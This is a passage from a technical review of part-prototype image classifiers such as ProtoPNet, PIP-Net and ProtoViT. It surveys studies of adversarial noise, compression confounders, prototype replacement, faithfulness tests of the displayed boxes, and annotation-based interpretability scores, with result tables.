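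(mean similarity to the prototype over S′) − (mean similarity to the prototype over S)

without changing any pixel value by more than 8/255, or about 3% of the full range. The search method, projected gradient descent, repeatedly changes the pixel values by a small step in the direction that raises this difference, and trims any change that exceeds the limit. Hoffmann and colleagues used 40 steps of 2/255 and added noise only to the relevant parts of the photograph.

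People cannot see the resulting noise, but it changed where the prototypes matched. In one example, the network matched a head prototype to the bird's stomach, with a higher similarity than the head had received in the clean photograph. The network still classified all the noisy photographs correctly, so someone who checked only the predictions would not notice the change. The architecture partly explains this, because ProtoPNet's scores do not depend on a match's position, and a match on the stomach counts as much toward the species as an equally similar one on the head. The display was still faithful to the scores, because the stomach did have the highest similarity, but the prototype no longer stood for heads.

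To measure how often this works, Hoffmann and colleagues drew 200 correctly classified test photographs for each of two backbones and tried to change where the five most similar prototypes matched in each photograph. They counted a photograph as a success if, for at least one of the five, another position became more similar to the prototype than the original one. The success rate was 99.5% with ResNet-18 and 93.0% with ResNet-34. The criterion is generous, since one prototype in five is enough and the new position may be a neighbouring cell that still shows part of the head. The share of explanations that become absurd may therefore be lower than these rates.

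Hoffmann and colleagues concede that the result is not very surprising, because crafted noise disturbs all deep networks. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues, 2025) compares ConvNeXt, an ordinary network trained to recognise birds from recordings, with AudioProtoPNet, which adds prototypes to the same backbone. Under weak noise crafted to cause errors, ConvNeXt scored 0.02 and AudioProtoPNet 0.03 on a measure of retained performance, where 1 means no loss, so the prototypes neither caused nor removed the weakness. But a prototype network, unlike an ordinary one, offers visual resemblance as the reason for its decision, so a hidden change in what it counts as similar undermines the explanation even when the prediction is right.

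### Training against crafted noise

Adversarial training, the standard defence, adds noise crafted to mislead the network and penalises the resulting errors. Hoffmann and colleagues tried a fast version on two backbones. The method is meant to protect predictions, and it was not obvious that it would also protect the positions of matches. The table gives their results in per cent. The attack in the third column is designed to cause misclassification.

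| Backbone and training | Accuracy, clean photographs | Accuracy under attack | Photographs in which noise moved a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard | 75.8 | 0.0 | 99.5 |
| ResNet-18, adversarial | 56.3 | 15.8 | 34.0 |
| ResNet-34, standard | 79.6 | 0.0 | 93.0 |
| ResNet-34, adversarial | 58.8 | 24.2 | 27.0 |

The training made matches much harder to move, but it lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points, and noise still moved a match in more than a quarter of the photographs.

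Heinrich and colleagues used a newer form of adversarial training on AudioProtoPNet and found no such drop in performance. The network's mean score on clean recordings, which measures how well it ranks recordings that contain a species above those that don't, rose from 0.38 to 0.42. They also crafted noise to make part of a recording match a randomly chosen prototype. At a noise limit of 0.1, the training raised a score that combines retained performance with resistance to this distortion from 0.27 to 0.65.

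The gain on clean recordings may depend on the task. The training recordings mostly feature single birds, while the test recordings come from field microphones that pick up wind, traffic and several species at once. Training with noise may prepare a network for such conditions, and the gains tended to be larger where the test and training recordings differed more. CUB-200-2011 has no comparable difference between its training and test photographs. Heinrich and colleagues warn that their results may not apply even to other kinds of sound. The protection was also limited, since every model they tested, however it was trained, lost nearly all its performance against noise crafted to cause errors when the limit on that noise was 0.05 or more.

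Another approach limits how much the backbone can magnify a small change. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, point out that an unconstrained backbone can turn an arbitrarily small change in the image into an arbitrarily large one in latent space. A backbone is *L-Lipschitz* if the distance between two feature vectors is at most L times the distance between their images. Khan and colleagues prove that if no shift in latent space shorter than r changes the predicted class, and the backbone is L-Lipschitz around the image, then no change to the image smaller than r/L changes the class.

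The theorem concerns the class, but the same reasoning gives a bound for the position of a match. Suppose a prototype is at distance d₁ from the head patch and at a larger distance d₂ from the stomach patch. A change of length s in the image can move each patch's feature vector by at most Ls. The head remains the better match as long as d₁ + Ls < d₂ − Ls, or

s < (d₂ − d₁) / 2L

This requirement is hard to meet for photographs. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, and changing each by 8/255 gives a Euclidean distance of about 12.2. If d₁ is 0.14 and d₂ is 1, the bound covers such a change only if L is below about 0.035, so the backbone would have to shrink every change at least 28-fold while still distinguishing different species. A backbone that gave every image the same features would be perfectly stable but useless, as Khan and colleagues note for classifiers in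 general.

One training method adds random noise to training images and penalises the backbone when it magnifies the noise too much. On handwritten digits from MNIST, the model with both prototypes and this penalty kept about 52.9% accuracy under an attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.20. All the models without the penalty essentially collapsed. The training checks only a sample of possible changes, so the theorem does not certify the finished network. The prototypes also represent whole images, so the experiment does not test the effect on part prototypes.

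### Compression as a confounder

The second experiment in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* used JPEG compression, which makes files smaller by discarding detail and leaves traces that people barely notice. Hoffmann and colleagues randomly chose 100 of the 200 bird species and compressed all the training images of those species at 20% quality, leaving images of the other 100 unchanged. Something similar could happen without an attacker if a dataset combined images from several sources.

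After training, they took test photographs of the compressed species and compressed them in the same way. When the network classified a compressed photograph correctly, they recorded the prototype with the highest similarity and then tested the uncompressed original. In their examples, the similarity fell sharply although the two versions looked alike, and it fell by different amounts for different prototypes. In the three photographs they examined in detail, the prototypes that best matched the compressed version were often not those that best matched the original, so the network's explanations would differ for two pictures that look the same.

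The test accuracies are more systematic evidence than these selected examples. The table combines accuracies, in per cent, from several parts of the paper.

| Backbone | Trained and tested on ordinary photographs | Trained with 100 compressed species, tested with the same compression | Same network, tested without compression | Trained with random compression, tested without compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
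| ResNet-18 | 75.75 | 80.19 | 44.75 | 76.32 |
| ResNet-34 | 79.58 | 82.14 | 46.12 | 77.70 |
| VGG-19 | 76.39 | 81.08 | 49.60 | 76.30 |

Compression raised accuracy by 2.6 to 4.7 points when the test images had it too, probably because the traces narrowed the choice to half of the species. The traces are thus a confounder, like the twig behind the crested bird, and using them improves accuracy on a test set that also contains them. When the test images were not compressed, accuracy fell by 31 to 36 points. Half of the species had never been compressed, so their photographs were the same in both tests and the whole drop came from the other half. If the two halves contain about the same number of photographs, accuracy on that other half fell by 63 to 72 points.

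The display put a box around part of the bird and showed a similar part of another bird. It did not show that the match depended strongly on compression traces spread over the whole image. A box can show where a match occurs, but not whether the match depends on shape, colour or compression.

The set-up is severe because the compression is strong and affects every photograph of half the species and none of the others. If some photographs of every species had been compressed, the traces would have been less useful for predicting the class labels. Hoffmann and colleagues suspect that other disturbances, such as the noise in MRI and ultrasound images, have similar effects, but they did not test them. They worry more about medical images because a strange match is easy to spot on a bird and much harder to spot on a scan. They present their findings as a call for caution and do not dispute that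 prototypes are generally useful.

To remedy the compression problem, Hoffmann and colleagues gave every training image a 50% chance of compression, whatever its species, so that compression no longer indicated the class. The similarities became much less erratic, although some of the problem remained. On uncompressed photographs, accuracy was within two points of ordinary training, as the last column shows. On the test set with 100 compressed species, it fell from 80–82% to 75–77%, mostly because the networks could no longer use compression to identify species. This remedy only works if somebody already suspects compression, because class labels don't identify the disturbances that a network should ignore.

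Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, designed a milder test. They raise brightness, contrast and saturation by 12.5%, shift the hue slightly, and add 5% noise, a light blur and JPEG compression at 90% quality, all at once. They then measure how far each prototype's best match moves and how much its similarity changes. They apply the test to ProtoPNet, to its variant ProtoPool, in which classes share prototypes, and to PIP-Net. One of PIP-Net's loss terms pushes two altered versions of the same patch towards the same prototype. This builds part of the two-way condition into training without explanation labels. It teaches the network to ignore the chosen alterations, but does not ensure that different patches with the same prototype look alike to people.

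### Car patches as bird prototypes

In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) replaced the prototypes without changing the photographs. They used ProtoViT, a prototype classifier built on a vision transformer, which divides an image into small patches and relates them to one another. Each prototype combines up to four patches, and training includes a projection step like ProtoPNet's.

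Baniecki and Biecek trained ProtoViT on the bird dataset and made it use prototypes from a dataset of car photographs. In the simpler of their two methods, they ran the projection step on car photographs instead of bird photographs. Since projection considers only images of the prototype's own class, they assigned the cars to bird species at random. In the other method, they took a fully trained bird classifier and replaced each prototype with the features of the nearest patches from all the car photographs. They then fine-tuned the last layer to predict the bird species.

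The table gives the mean test accuracy on birds over five runs, in per cent. For comparison, the last column shows the effect of replacing the prototypes with patches from 13 bird species not in the dataset.

| Backbone | Original bird prototypes | Cars, projection only | Cars, nearest patches and fine-tuning | Unfamiliar birds, nearest patches and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 85.6 |
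| DeiT-Small | 86.1 | 77.1 | 83.6 | 84.2 |
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5 | 68.6 | 77.8 | 79.7 |

With nearest patches and fine-tuning, using car prototypes lowered the score by 1.5 points with the first backbone, 2.5 with the second and 6.7 with the smallest. Most of this loss was not due to the patches showing cars, because patches from unfamiliar birds scored at most 1.9 points higher than car patches, and no higher with CaiT-XXS-24.

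Nearest-patch matching keeps the new prototypes close to the old ones in latent space, so their similarities to a bird photograph change less. With random assignment, each species' prototypes can be matched to only about one two-hundredth of the car photographs, so the nearest patch is likely to be further away. Fine-tuning then adjusts the weights to the changes that remain. The last layer needs similarities that differ between species, whatever the prototypes depict. It can use similarities to cars much as a position on a map can be worked out from its distances to any well-spread set of landmarks.

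High accuracy therefore does not show that prototypes are meaningful. An accuracy of 85.7% is possible whether the prototypes come from birds of the right species or from cars. The experiment does not show that the original bird prototypes were meaningless. Some of the car matches are based on a visible similarity. One prototype matches orange areas on both birds and cars, and another matches black wings with black car doors. Colour is a reliable way to identify many bird species, so these prototypes may be coherent even though they come from cars. A shared feature is harder to find in a prototype that matches birds' bellies with headlights. Baniecki and Biecek warn against trusting either impression, since people tend to find the resemblance they are looking for.

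The replacement also requires full control of the model, and ordinary training would never project a bird prototype onto a car. Anyone who saw the whole source photograph would notice the car, though a small crop might hide it. But an accurate model can have poor prototypes even without such manipulation. Carretero and colleagues removed two mechanisms from their own model, one that keeps prototypes from collapsing into one another and one that ties each prototype to a single region. Accuracy stayed the same, but each prototype matched the same annotated bird part much less consistently, and those matches were less stable under noise.

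A more direct approach is to measure whether matched images look alike. *Engram Memory Network* (2026) describes a model whose prototypes scored 17.06% better, on average over five datasets, than those of the best earlier model in the comparison. The paper uses two formulas for visual similarity, LPIPS and DISTS, as proxies for human judgements, which were not feasible to collect on that scale. Both formulas use features from neural networks, so they may share some of the blind spots they are supposed to detect.

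The car replacement can't be applied to designs without projection, as Baniecki and Biecek acknowledge. In PIP-Net, for example, the backbone produces a stack of maps, each of which directly gives the strength of one prototype at every position in the image, so there is no stored prototype vector to exchange for a car patch. But this also removes the fixed link between a prototype and a training patch. The pictures that illustrate a PIP-Net prototype are images in which its map has high values, and somebody has to choose the collection they come from. If that collection contained only cars, the pictures would show car parts without any change to the model or its accuracy. Crafted noise can also still move a match in designs without projection, because it alters the image before the backbone processes it.

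## Tests of whether the displayed explanation accounts for the decision

The picture shown for a prototype can be misleading even when the prototype represents a sound feature. The software draws the boxes in a separate step that doesn't affect the prediction, so a box can surround pixels that hardly affected the score. A display of only the few strongest prototypes can also omit matches whose removal would have changed the predicted class.

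### Why an enlarged map can mislead

ProtoPNet enlarges its 7 by 7 similarity map to the size of the photograph, as if each feature vector described only the 32 by 32 pixels under its grid cell. The vector depends on a much larger region, its receptive field, because each convolutional layer combines a position with its neighbours. A layer whose kernel is k positions wide adds (k − 1) × s pixels to the width of the receptive field, where s is the distance in pixels between neighbouring positions in the layer's input. Each pooling layer doubles s, so a kernel of the same width adds more in later layers.

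The VGG-19 backbone has five blocks of convolutional layers with kernels of width 3, and each block ends with a pooling layer. The receptive field is 6 pixels wide after the first block, then 16, 52, 124 and 268. The image is 224 pixels wide, so a feature vector in the centre of the grid depends on all of it. For a corner cell, much of the receptive field falls outside the image, but the rest still covers 150 by 150 pixels, or 45% of the image, while the cell itself covers 2%. Averaged over the 49 cells, the receptive field covers about 70% of the image, and *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* gives the same figure. For most of the other backbones used in this family of models, the average is 100%.

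A receptive field shows which pixels can affect a vector, but not how much each one does. Pixels near the middle usually have the most influence, so a box may still be roughly right. But enlarging the map can also put the box in the wrong place. *Keep the Faith* (Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues, 2023) proves this with a 3 by 3 pixel image and a network of two convolutional layers. Each layer shifts its input one step down and to the right, and the second keeps only every other position. If the top left pixel is 1 and the rest are 0, the first layer moves the 1 to the centre and the second moves it to the bottom right of a 2 by 2 output. The enlarged map then highlights the bottom right of the image, although the value came from the top left. Trained networks do not necessarily shift their inputs like this, but if they did, enlarging the map would not correct for it.

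The rectangle adds another error because it has to contain all the highest values in the enlarged map. If two distant cells have similarly high values, it also covers the area between them, which can be most of the photograph.

### Deleting the highlighted pixels

If a display highlights the pixels that produced a match, deleting those pixels should lower the similarity. Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues ran this test in *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023). They tested ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, a related model that classifies images by checking for prototypes along the branches of a decision tree. They compared the enlarged map with two methods that trace a similarity back to the pixels. SmoothGrads averages, over several noisy copies of an image, how strongly each pixel affects the similarity. Prototype relevance propagation (PRP) passes the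 similarity back through the network layer by layer and divides it among the pixels.

For each method, they blackened the highest-ranked pixels in steps of 0.1% of the image, up to 2%. At each step they divided the new similarity at the original best position by the original similarity, then averaged these ratios. An average near 1 means that the highlighted pixels hardly affected the similarity. The longer version of the study, *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023), explains that they stopped at 2% because blackening more would produce images unlike any the network had learned from, which could by itself lower the similarity.

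The table gives the average ratios for matches in test photographs. Lower is better.

| Model, backbone and images | Enlarged map | SmoothGrads | PRP | Random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, VGG-19, cropped birds | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet-50, cropped birds | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet-50, cars | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| ProtoTree, ResNet-50, full bird photographs | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
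| ProtoTree, ResNet-50, cars | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.97 |

The enlarged map did worst of the three methods in every row. For ProtoPNet on cropped birds, it was clearly better than random pixels and only somewhat worse than the other two methods, probably because the bird fills most of a cropped image, so the map is likely to land on it. For ProtoTree on full photographs, it was barely better than chance.

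The ratios are less suitable for comparing the two models, because the models convert distance into similarity by different formulas. With ε = 0.0001, ProtoPNet's similarity falls by 80% as the squared distance rises from 0 to 0.19, while ProtoTree's, which is e^(−d²), falls that far only at a squared distance of 1.61. ProtoPNet's steep drop near zero distance may also help explain why its ratios were much lower on the photographs its prototypes came from (0.39 instead of 0.71 for the enlarged map with ResNet-50), since a prototype matches its own source patch perfectly.

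A misplaced box can make a sound model look biased. Xu-Darme and colleagues used bird outlines from CUB-200-2011 to count displayed patches that overlapped the bird by less than 5%. With enlarged maps, 51.9% of ProtoTree's matches in test photographs seemed to show background, compared with 14.5% with SmoothGrads and 0.5% with PRP. For ProtoPNet with VGG-19 on cropped images, PRP reduced the share only from 23.3% to 16.6%.

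Much of ProtoTree's apparent reliance on branches and leaves was therefore a display error. The exact share is uncertain because the two better methods differ by a factor of almost 30. An inaccurate display can also hide a real bias, for example when a network relies on a watermark but the box lands on the object beside it. Counting background boxes is a poor test of relevance unless the boxes are accurate.

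### Axioms for a map of pixels

Wolf and colleagues started from general requirements instead of a test on images. They call a map of pixel contributions faithful if it satisfies six axioms from earlier work on explanation methods:

- **Sensitivity.** If changing a pixel changes the output, the pixel's contribution is not zero.
- **Implementation invariance.** Two models that give the same output for every input get the same contributions.
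- **Completeness.** The contributions add up to the difference between the output for the image and the output for a baseline.
- **Dummy.** A pixel that never affects the output has a contribution of zero.
- **Linearity.** If a model is a weighted sum of other models, its contributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- **Symmetry.** Two pixels that the model treats interchangeably get equal contributions.

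ProtoPNet's maps break several of these. In the 3 by 3 example, the map violates the dummy axiom by giving credit to a pixel with no effect. The maps are not complete, because each distance comes from a single feature vector and the values across the map do not add up to it. Cutting the map off at the 95th percentile violates sensitivity, because it hides pixels that had some effect. Wolf and colleagues also object to the logarithm, which makes the class score a nonlinear function of the distances. This objection is weaker, because the last layer's sum is still exact when starting from the similarities.

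The alternative, ProtoPFaith, removes the logarithm and calculates Shapley values, which satisfy all six axioms. A pixel's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that pixel is added, taken over every order in which the pixels can be added, with absent pixels replaced by a baseline. Suppose an image has two pixels, A and B, and the model's output is 0 with neither, 2 with A alone, 0 with B alone and 6 with both. A adds 2 if it comes first and 6 if it comes second, so its value is 4. B adds 0 or 4, so its value is 2, and the two values add up to 6. Exact calculation is impractical for a photograph because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so ProtoPFaith uses an approximation that needs only a few runs of the network.

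In their deletion test, Wolf and colleagues took each prototype's source image, where the distance to the prototype is zero, and removed the pixels ranked highest in the map. They subtracted the new distance from the old one, so a more negative score means the removed pixels mattered more. On the bird dataset, the average score was −0.0004 for ProtoPNet's maps and −3.72 for ProtoPFaith's. The scores were −0.0018 and −1.85 on dog photographs, and −0.0014 and −8.82 on chest X-rays.

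These gaps of more than a thousandfold are in the same direction as those Xu-Darme and colleagues found, but far larger. The two studies used different networks and ways of ranking pixels, and one measured distances while the other measured ratios of similarities. There is good evidence that enlarged maps are inferior, but the factor of a thousand probably depends on the set-up.

The more faithful maps were also harder to read. ProtoPFaith's maps for birds usually covered the head and body, and many included large areas of background. According to Wolf and colleagues, the prototypes drew on most of the image, so the display method was partly responsible for showing a small box.

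### Changing pixels outside the box

Someone who sees a box around a wing will assume that the rest of the photograph did not affect the match. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, test this assumption directly. They define the spatial misalignment of a prototype p on an image x as

Δ = max ‖sim(p, f(x)) − sim(p, f(x̄))‖

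where f is the backbone, sim gives the similarity map, and the maximum is over all images x̄ that differ from x only outside the highlighted region. If Δ is zero, nothing outside that region affects the map.

Nobody can check every such image, so the benchmark searches for a damaging one. It takes the prototype with the highest similarity in a test photograph, draws the box, and crafts noise outside the box to lower that similarity. It then records four changes:

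- The change in location is 1 minus the overlap of the old and new boxes divided by their combined area. If a box 50 pixels square moves 25 pixels sideways, the result is 1 − 1,250/3,750, or about 0.67.
- The change in activation is the share of the similarity that is lost. In one illustrated case it was 75%, although the pixels inside the box had not changed.
- The change in rank is the number of additional prototypes from wrong classes that now score higher than the original one.
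- The change in accuracy is the difference between the accuracies on the original and altered images.

Because the noise is crafted, a large change proves that the outside pixels can affect the match, but not that they affected it much in the original photograph. As in the experiment that moved a head prototype's match to the stomach, some of the loss may reflect the general fragility of deep networks.

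Sacha and colleagues also propose a remedy that needs no explanation labels. During training, the network processes each image twice, the second time with everything outside a prototype's highlighted region masked. An extra loss term penalises differences between the two similarity maps, which discourages influence from outside the region but does not rule it out. Training can also cover as many as six random rectangles in an image with grey or noise, which favours prototypes that depend on small regions. They report that these measures reduce misalignment in existing models.

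### Architectures that restrict outside influence

*Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* presents PixPNet, a model that limits the receptive field of its backbone. An algorithm calculates exactly which pixels each feature vector can depend on, and the display shows that region instead of an enlarged grid cell, so pixels outside the box cannot affect the match. The box still doesn't show which pixels inside it mattered, and a small receptive field excludes surroundings that could clarify an ambiguous patch. The paper nevertheless describes PixPNet's accuracy as competitive with that of other part-prototype networks.

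Vision transformers need a different solution because their attention layers let all patches exchange information. Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, measured how much existing models depend on this exchange. They passed each explained region through the network without the other patches and had the model classify the image from these isolated regions. They also retrained the last layers under the same restriction. The table gives accuracies on CUB-200-2011 in per cent. ProtoPFormer, like ProtoViT, adapts ProtoPNet to transformers, and PDiscoFormer classifies from a fixed set of parts that it discovers itself.

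| Model | Normal use | Isolated regions | Isolated regions, last layers retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet with a transformer backbone | 82.9 | 42.6 | 54.3 |
| ProtoPFormer | 84.0 | 35.7 | 43.1 |
| ProtoViT | 82.5 | 0.7 | 15.4 |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8 | 55.9 | 85.1 |

The middle column overstates the dependence, since these networks had never processed a part on its own and may fail only because the input is unfamiliar. In the last column, which is a fairer test, PDiscoFormer recovered most of its accuracy, but the three prototype models remained 29 to 67 points below their normal results. The choice of regions also affects accuracy. ProtoViT reached 44.8% when Tomczyk and colleagues gave it larger, better-defined parts from their own model.

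A test on pixels gave a similar result. Replacing a part with the average colour of the image left the evidence ProtoPNet attributed to that part at 83.7% of its former value on average. Most of this evidence must have come from elsewhere in the photograph.

Their own model, IsoPartFormer, divides a bird into six parts without using part annotations and processes each part separately. It also processes each of the 15 possible pairs of parts, so that it can use relations between them. It compares every part and pair with a learned prototype for each class, and the class's logit is the exact sum of these comparisons:

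logit = sum of the terms for single parts + sum of the terms for pairs

A beak patch can affect the beak term and the terms for pairs that include the beak, but not the wing term. In a swap test on fine-grained datasets, replacing one part with the same part from another class changed the other parts' terms by at most 0.044.

IsoPartFormer reached 91.9% accuracy on the birds, against 92.6% for the same model with unrestricted attention. Across birds, aircraft and cars, with two sizes of backbone, isolation lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 3.2 points. The contribution that the model assigned to each part had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the effect of removing that part, where 1 would mean a perfect match in order. No competing model exceeded 0.34.

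The rest of the image can still affect a part's term indirectly, because the model uses features of the whole image to decide which patches belong to the part and weights the part by its share of the bird's area.

### Whether the displayed prototypes are enough

Even if the box around every match is accurate, the displayed matches may not explain the choice of class. In the woodpecker example, the three matches shown contributed only about half of the points for the correct species. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) uses an invented example to show that the same list of matches can fit two different predictions.

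The example has two classes, emperor penguin and royal penguin, and five prototypes. The names are only for the reader's convenience.

| Prototype | Similarity, first image | Similarity, second image | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 1 | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 3 | 7 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back and white belly | 1 | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal beak | 8 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
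| Royal's yellow crests | 2 | 2 | 0 | 15 |

For the first image, the emperor score is 10 + 30 + 7 = 47 and the royal score is 5 + 80 + 30 = 115, so the network chooses the royal penguin. A display of the strongest prototype shows the royal beak with a similarity of 8. For the second image, the display is the same, but the emperor score is now 60 + 70 + 7 = 137, so the network chooses the emperor penguin.

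An abductive latent explanation is a set of statements about an image's similarities to the prototypes that guarantees the prediction, so every image that satisfies the statements must get the same class. The simplest version lists prototypes from most to least similar, and every unlisted prototype is at most as similar as the last one listed. The algorithm extends the list until no combination of similarities that the list allows can change the class.

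Listing only the royal beak is not enough, because the other four similarities could each be anywhere from 0 to 8. In the worst case for the royal penguin, the crests are at 0 and the other three are at 8, which gives the emperor 216 points and the royal 120. Adding the neck patch, with its similarity of 3, limits the remaining similarities to 3 or less. The emperor then gets 81 points in the worst case and the royal gets 95, so the prediction is guaranteed. The neck patch is evidence for the emperor, but it belongs in the explanation because its low score rules out images like the second one.

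Soria and colleagues applied this method to ProtoPNets trained on seven datasets, with ten prototypes per class at the start. The table shows the average number of prototypes needed for a guaranteed explanation.

| Dataset | Prototypes at the start | Needed, all images | Needed, correct predictions | Needed, wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 100 | 8.8 | 8.8 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 41.4 | 36.9 | 61.9 |
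| CIFAR-100 | 1,000 | 896.6 | 867.6 | 940.8 |
| Oxford Flowers | 1,020 | 287.7 | 193.6 | 525.5 |
| Oxford Pets | 370 | 77.7 | 67.9 | 122.8 |
| Stanford Cars | 1,960 | 24.9 | 12.3 | 140.6 |
| CUB-200-2011 | 2,000 | 239.3 | 217.0 | 352.0 |

A person can inspect ten prototypes but not 239. The averages don't quite support Soria and colleagues' conclusion that nearly all of these networks' usual explanations are misleading. A few very long explanations can raise an average, so although the average for correctly classified cars is 12.3 prototypes, many of those explanations may need ten or fewer. The method also allows for combinations of similarities that no real photograph could produce, so a shorter list might sometimes be enough in practice.

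Other versions of the method use geometry to rule out some impossible combinations. Their explanations list pairs of patches and prototypes. If a patch is at a distance of 0.1 from prototype A, and A is at a distance of 1 from prototype B, the triangle inequality puts the patch between 0.9 and 1.1 from B. Its similarity to B must then be between about 0.60 and 0.80, even if the explanation doesn't list that pair. The explanations needed 671 pairs on average for correctly classified birds, and all 98,000 possible pairs of 49 patches and 2,000 prototypes for misclassified ones.

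*Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to other prototype models and found that the length of the list depends strongly on the architecture. On CUB-200-2011, listing the strongest prototypes in order took an average of 314 for a newly trained ProtoPNet, 67 for ProtoPool and 18 for PIP-Net. The models had similar accuracies, between 82.5% and 83.9%. PIP-Net's list is shorter partly because its last layer has no negative weights and connects each class to few prototypes, so most prototypes cannot change the score of the predicted class. The similarities of each patch to all prototypes also add up to 1, so if the listed ones account for 0.95, no other can exceed 0.05 at that patch. However, the length of PIP-Net's list had a standard deviation of 38, so some birds needed far more than 18 prototypes.

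These tests all measure faithfulness, which can improve without coherence improving. When Tomczyk and colleagues isolated the parts in an early version of their model, the correlation between claimed and actual effects rose from 0.53 to 0.85, but the parts matched the birds' annotated anatomy no better than before. Refining the parts then raised that match from 60.0 to 68.6 out of 100, while the correlation stayed at 0.85. The tests also cannot establish relevance, because a network that identifies the crested bird by its twig would pass them if its explanation showed an accurate box around the twig.

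## Scoring prototypes against annotations kept out of training

Identifying what a prototype represents, such as a twig, requires information that the network was not given. Many image datasets include annotations that can help, such as marked bird parts or finer divisions of the classes. Researchers can train a network on class labels alone, freeze it, and then use these annotations to check what each prototype matches. Because the annotations were kept out of training, agreement with them is evidence about what the network learned from the class labels and any pretraining.

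In *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022) turned this design into two scores that later comparisons have adopted. They objected that earlier papers supported their claims with a few chosen pictures, and that human ratings are costly and subjective. A score based on annotations covers every prototype, and anyone with the dataset can reproduce it.

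### Consistency and stability

Both scores depend on which annotated parts a prototype matches. For a test image x, the software enlarges the prototype's similarity map to the size of the image and centres a box of fixed size on the highest value. The vector o(x) has one entry for each kind of part. An entry is 1 if the annotated point for that part is inside the box, and 0 otherwise. A box on a bird's face might contain the beak, the forehead and an eye, so o(x) would have three 1s.

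The consistency score averages these vectors over the n test images of the prototype's own class:

aᵢ = (number of test images with part i in the box) / n

A prototype is consistent if its largest aᵢ reaches a threshold μ, and the network's score is the share of its prototypes that are consistent:

consistency = (number of prototypes with max aᵢ ≥ μ) / (number of prototypes)

Suppose a species has ten test photographs and μ is 0.8. One prototype's box contains an eye in nine photographs and the beak in seven. Its largest average is 0.9, for the eye, which is above μ, so the prototype is consistent. Another prototype's box contains a wing in five photographs, the belly in three and the tail in two. This prototype is inconsistent because its largest average, for the wing, is only 0.5. A network with only these two prototypes would score 50%.

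The stability score compares the vectors before and after adding noise ξ to the image:

stability = average over prototypes of (share of test images with o(x) = o(x + ξ))

The noise is either random or designed to disturb the similarity map, as in the experiment that moved a head prototype's match to the stomach. If the vector stays the same in seven of ten photographs after noise is added, the prototype contributes 0.7 to the score. The vector counts as unchanged only if every entry stays the same, so a small shift that drops the beak from the box but keeps the eye counts as a change.

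A prototype that only ever matches background can have perfect stability, even though its consistency is zero. A box over leaves or sky contains no annotated part, so its vector is all zeros. If noise moves the box to another patch of leaves, the vector doesn't change, and the match counts as stable. As written, the consistency formula also divides by all test images of the class, including those in which the part is hidden, so a tail prototype could fail just because many of the birds face the camera.

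### Purity

Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023) introduced the purity score with *PIP-Net*, whose prototypes are first trained without class labels. They use a toy dataset of clip art to show how prototypes learned from class labels can be hard to interpret. Two children are happy if the picture contains a sun or a dog, and sad otherwise. A network trained to give all images of a class the same prototypes may learn a single prototype for both the sun and the dog, because the class label does not require separate prototypes for them. A person who sees a sun matched with a dog will not know what the prototype means.

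Purity measures this mixing. For the k image patches that match a prototype most strongly,

purity = max over parts i of (number of the k patches that contain part i) / k

If six of a prototype's ten strongest matches show a sun and four show a dog, its purity is 0.6. The network's score is the average purity of its prototypes. For birds, the calculation uses the part annotations of CUB-200-2011 and counts left and right versions of a part, such as the eyes, as the same part.

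Purity has no threshold, so it separates a prototype at 0.75 from one at 0.3, while a consistency score with μ = 0.8 counts both as failures. But purity covers only the strongest matches. A prototype whose ten strongest matches all show beaks may also match bellies and branches more weakly, and those weaker matches also add to class scores. Nauta and colleagues report that PIP-Net's prototypes correlate with the annotated parts and conclude that the model closes the gap between latent space and what people see. That conclusion is somewhat broader than the evidence, because two patches can both contain a wing and still look quite different.

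### Scores from 2022 to 2025

When Huang and colleagues first applied their scores, they concluded that existing part-prototype networks were not interpretable enough. They also proposed their own model, which later papers call EvalProtoPNet. *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024) reports further gains over earlier models with convolutional backbones. Its consistency scores were 3.8 to 9.4 points higher on four backbones, and its stability scores were 11 to 23.7 points higher, also on four backbones.

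By 2025, researchers had moved to stronger backbones. In *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained their own model and five earlier ones on three vision transformers pretrained on unlabelled images. They used only class labels for the training on birds. These are their results on CUB-200-2011, in per cent, with the largest of the three backbones (DINOv2 ViT-B) and five prototypes per class.

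| Model | Consistency | Stability | Distinctiveness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 1.3 | 63.8 | 12.0 | 88.2 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 2.8 | 80.4 | 10.3 | 88.1 |
| ProtoPool | 29.3 | 57.5 | 89.6 | 89.9 |
| TesNet | 58.6 | 74.6 | 81.9 | 90.4 |
| EvalProtoPNet | 67.8 | 74.4 | 72.1 | 90.1 |
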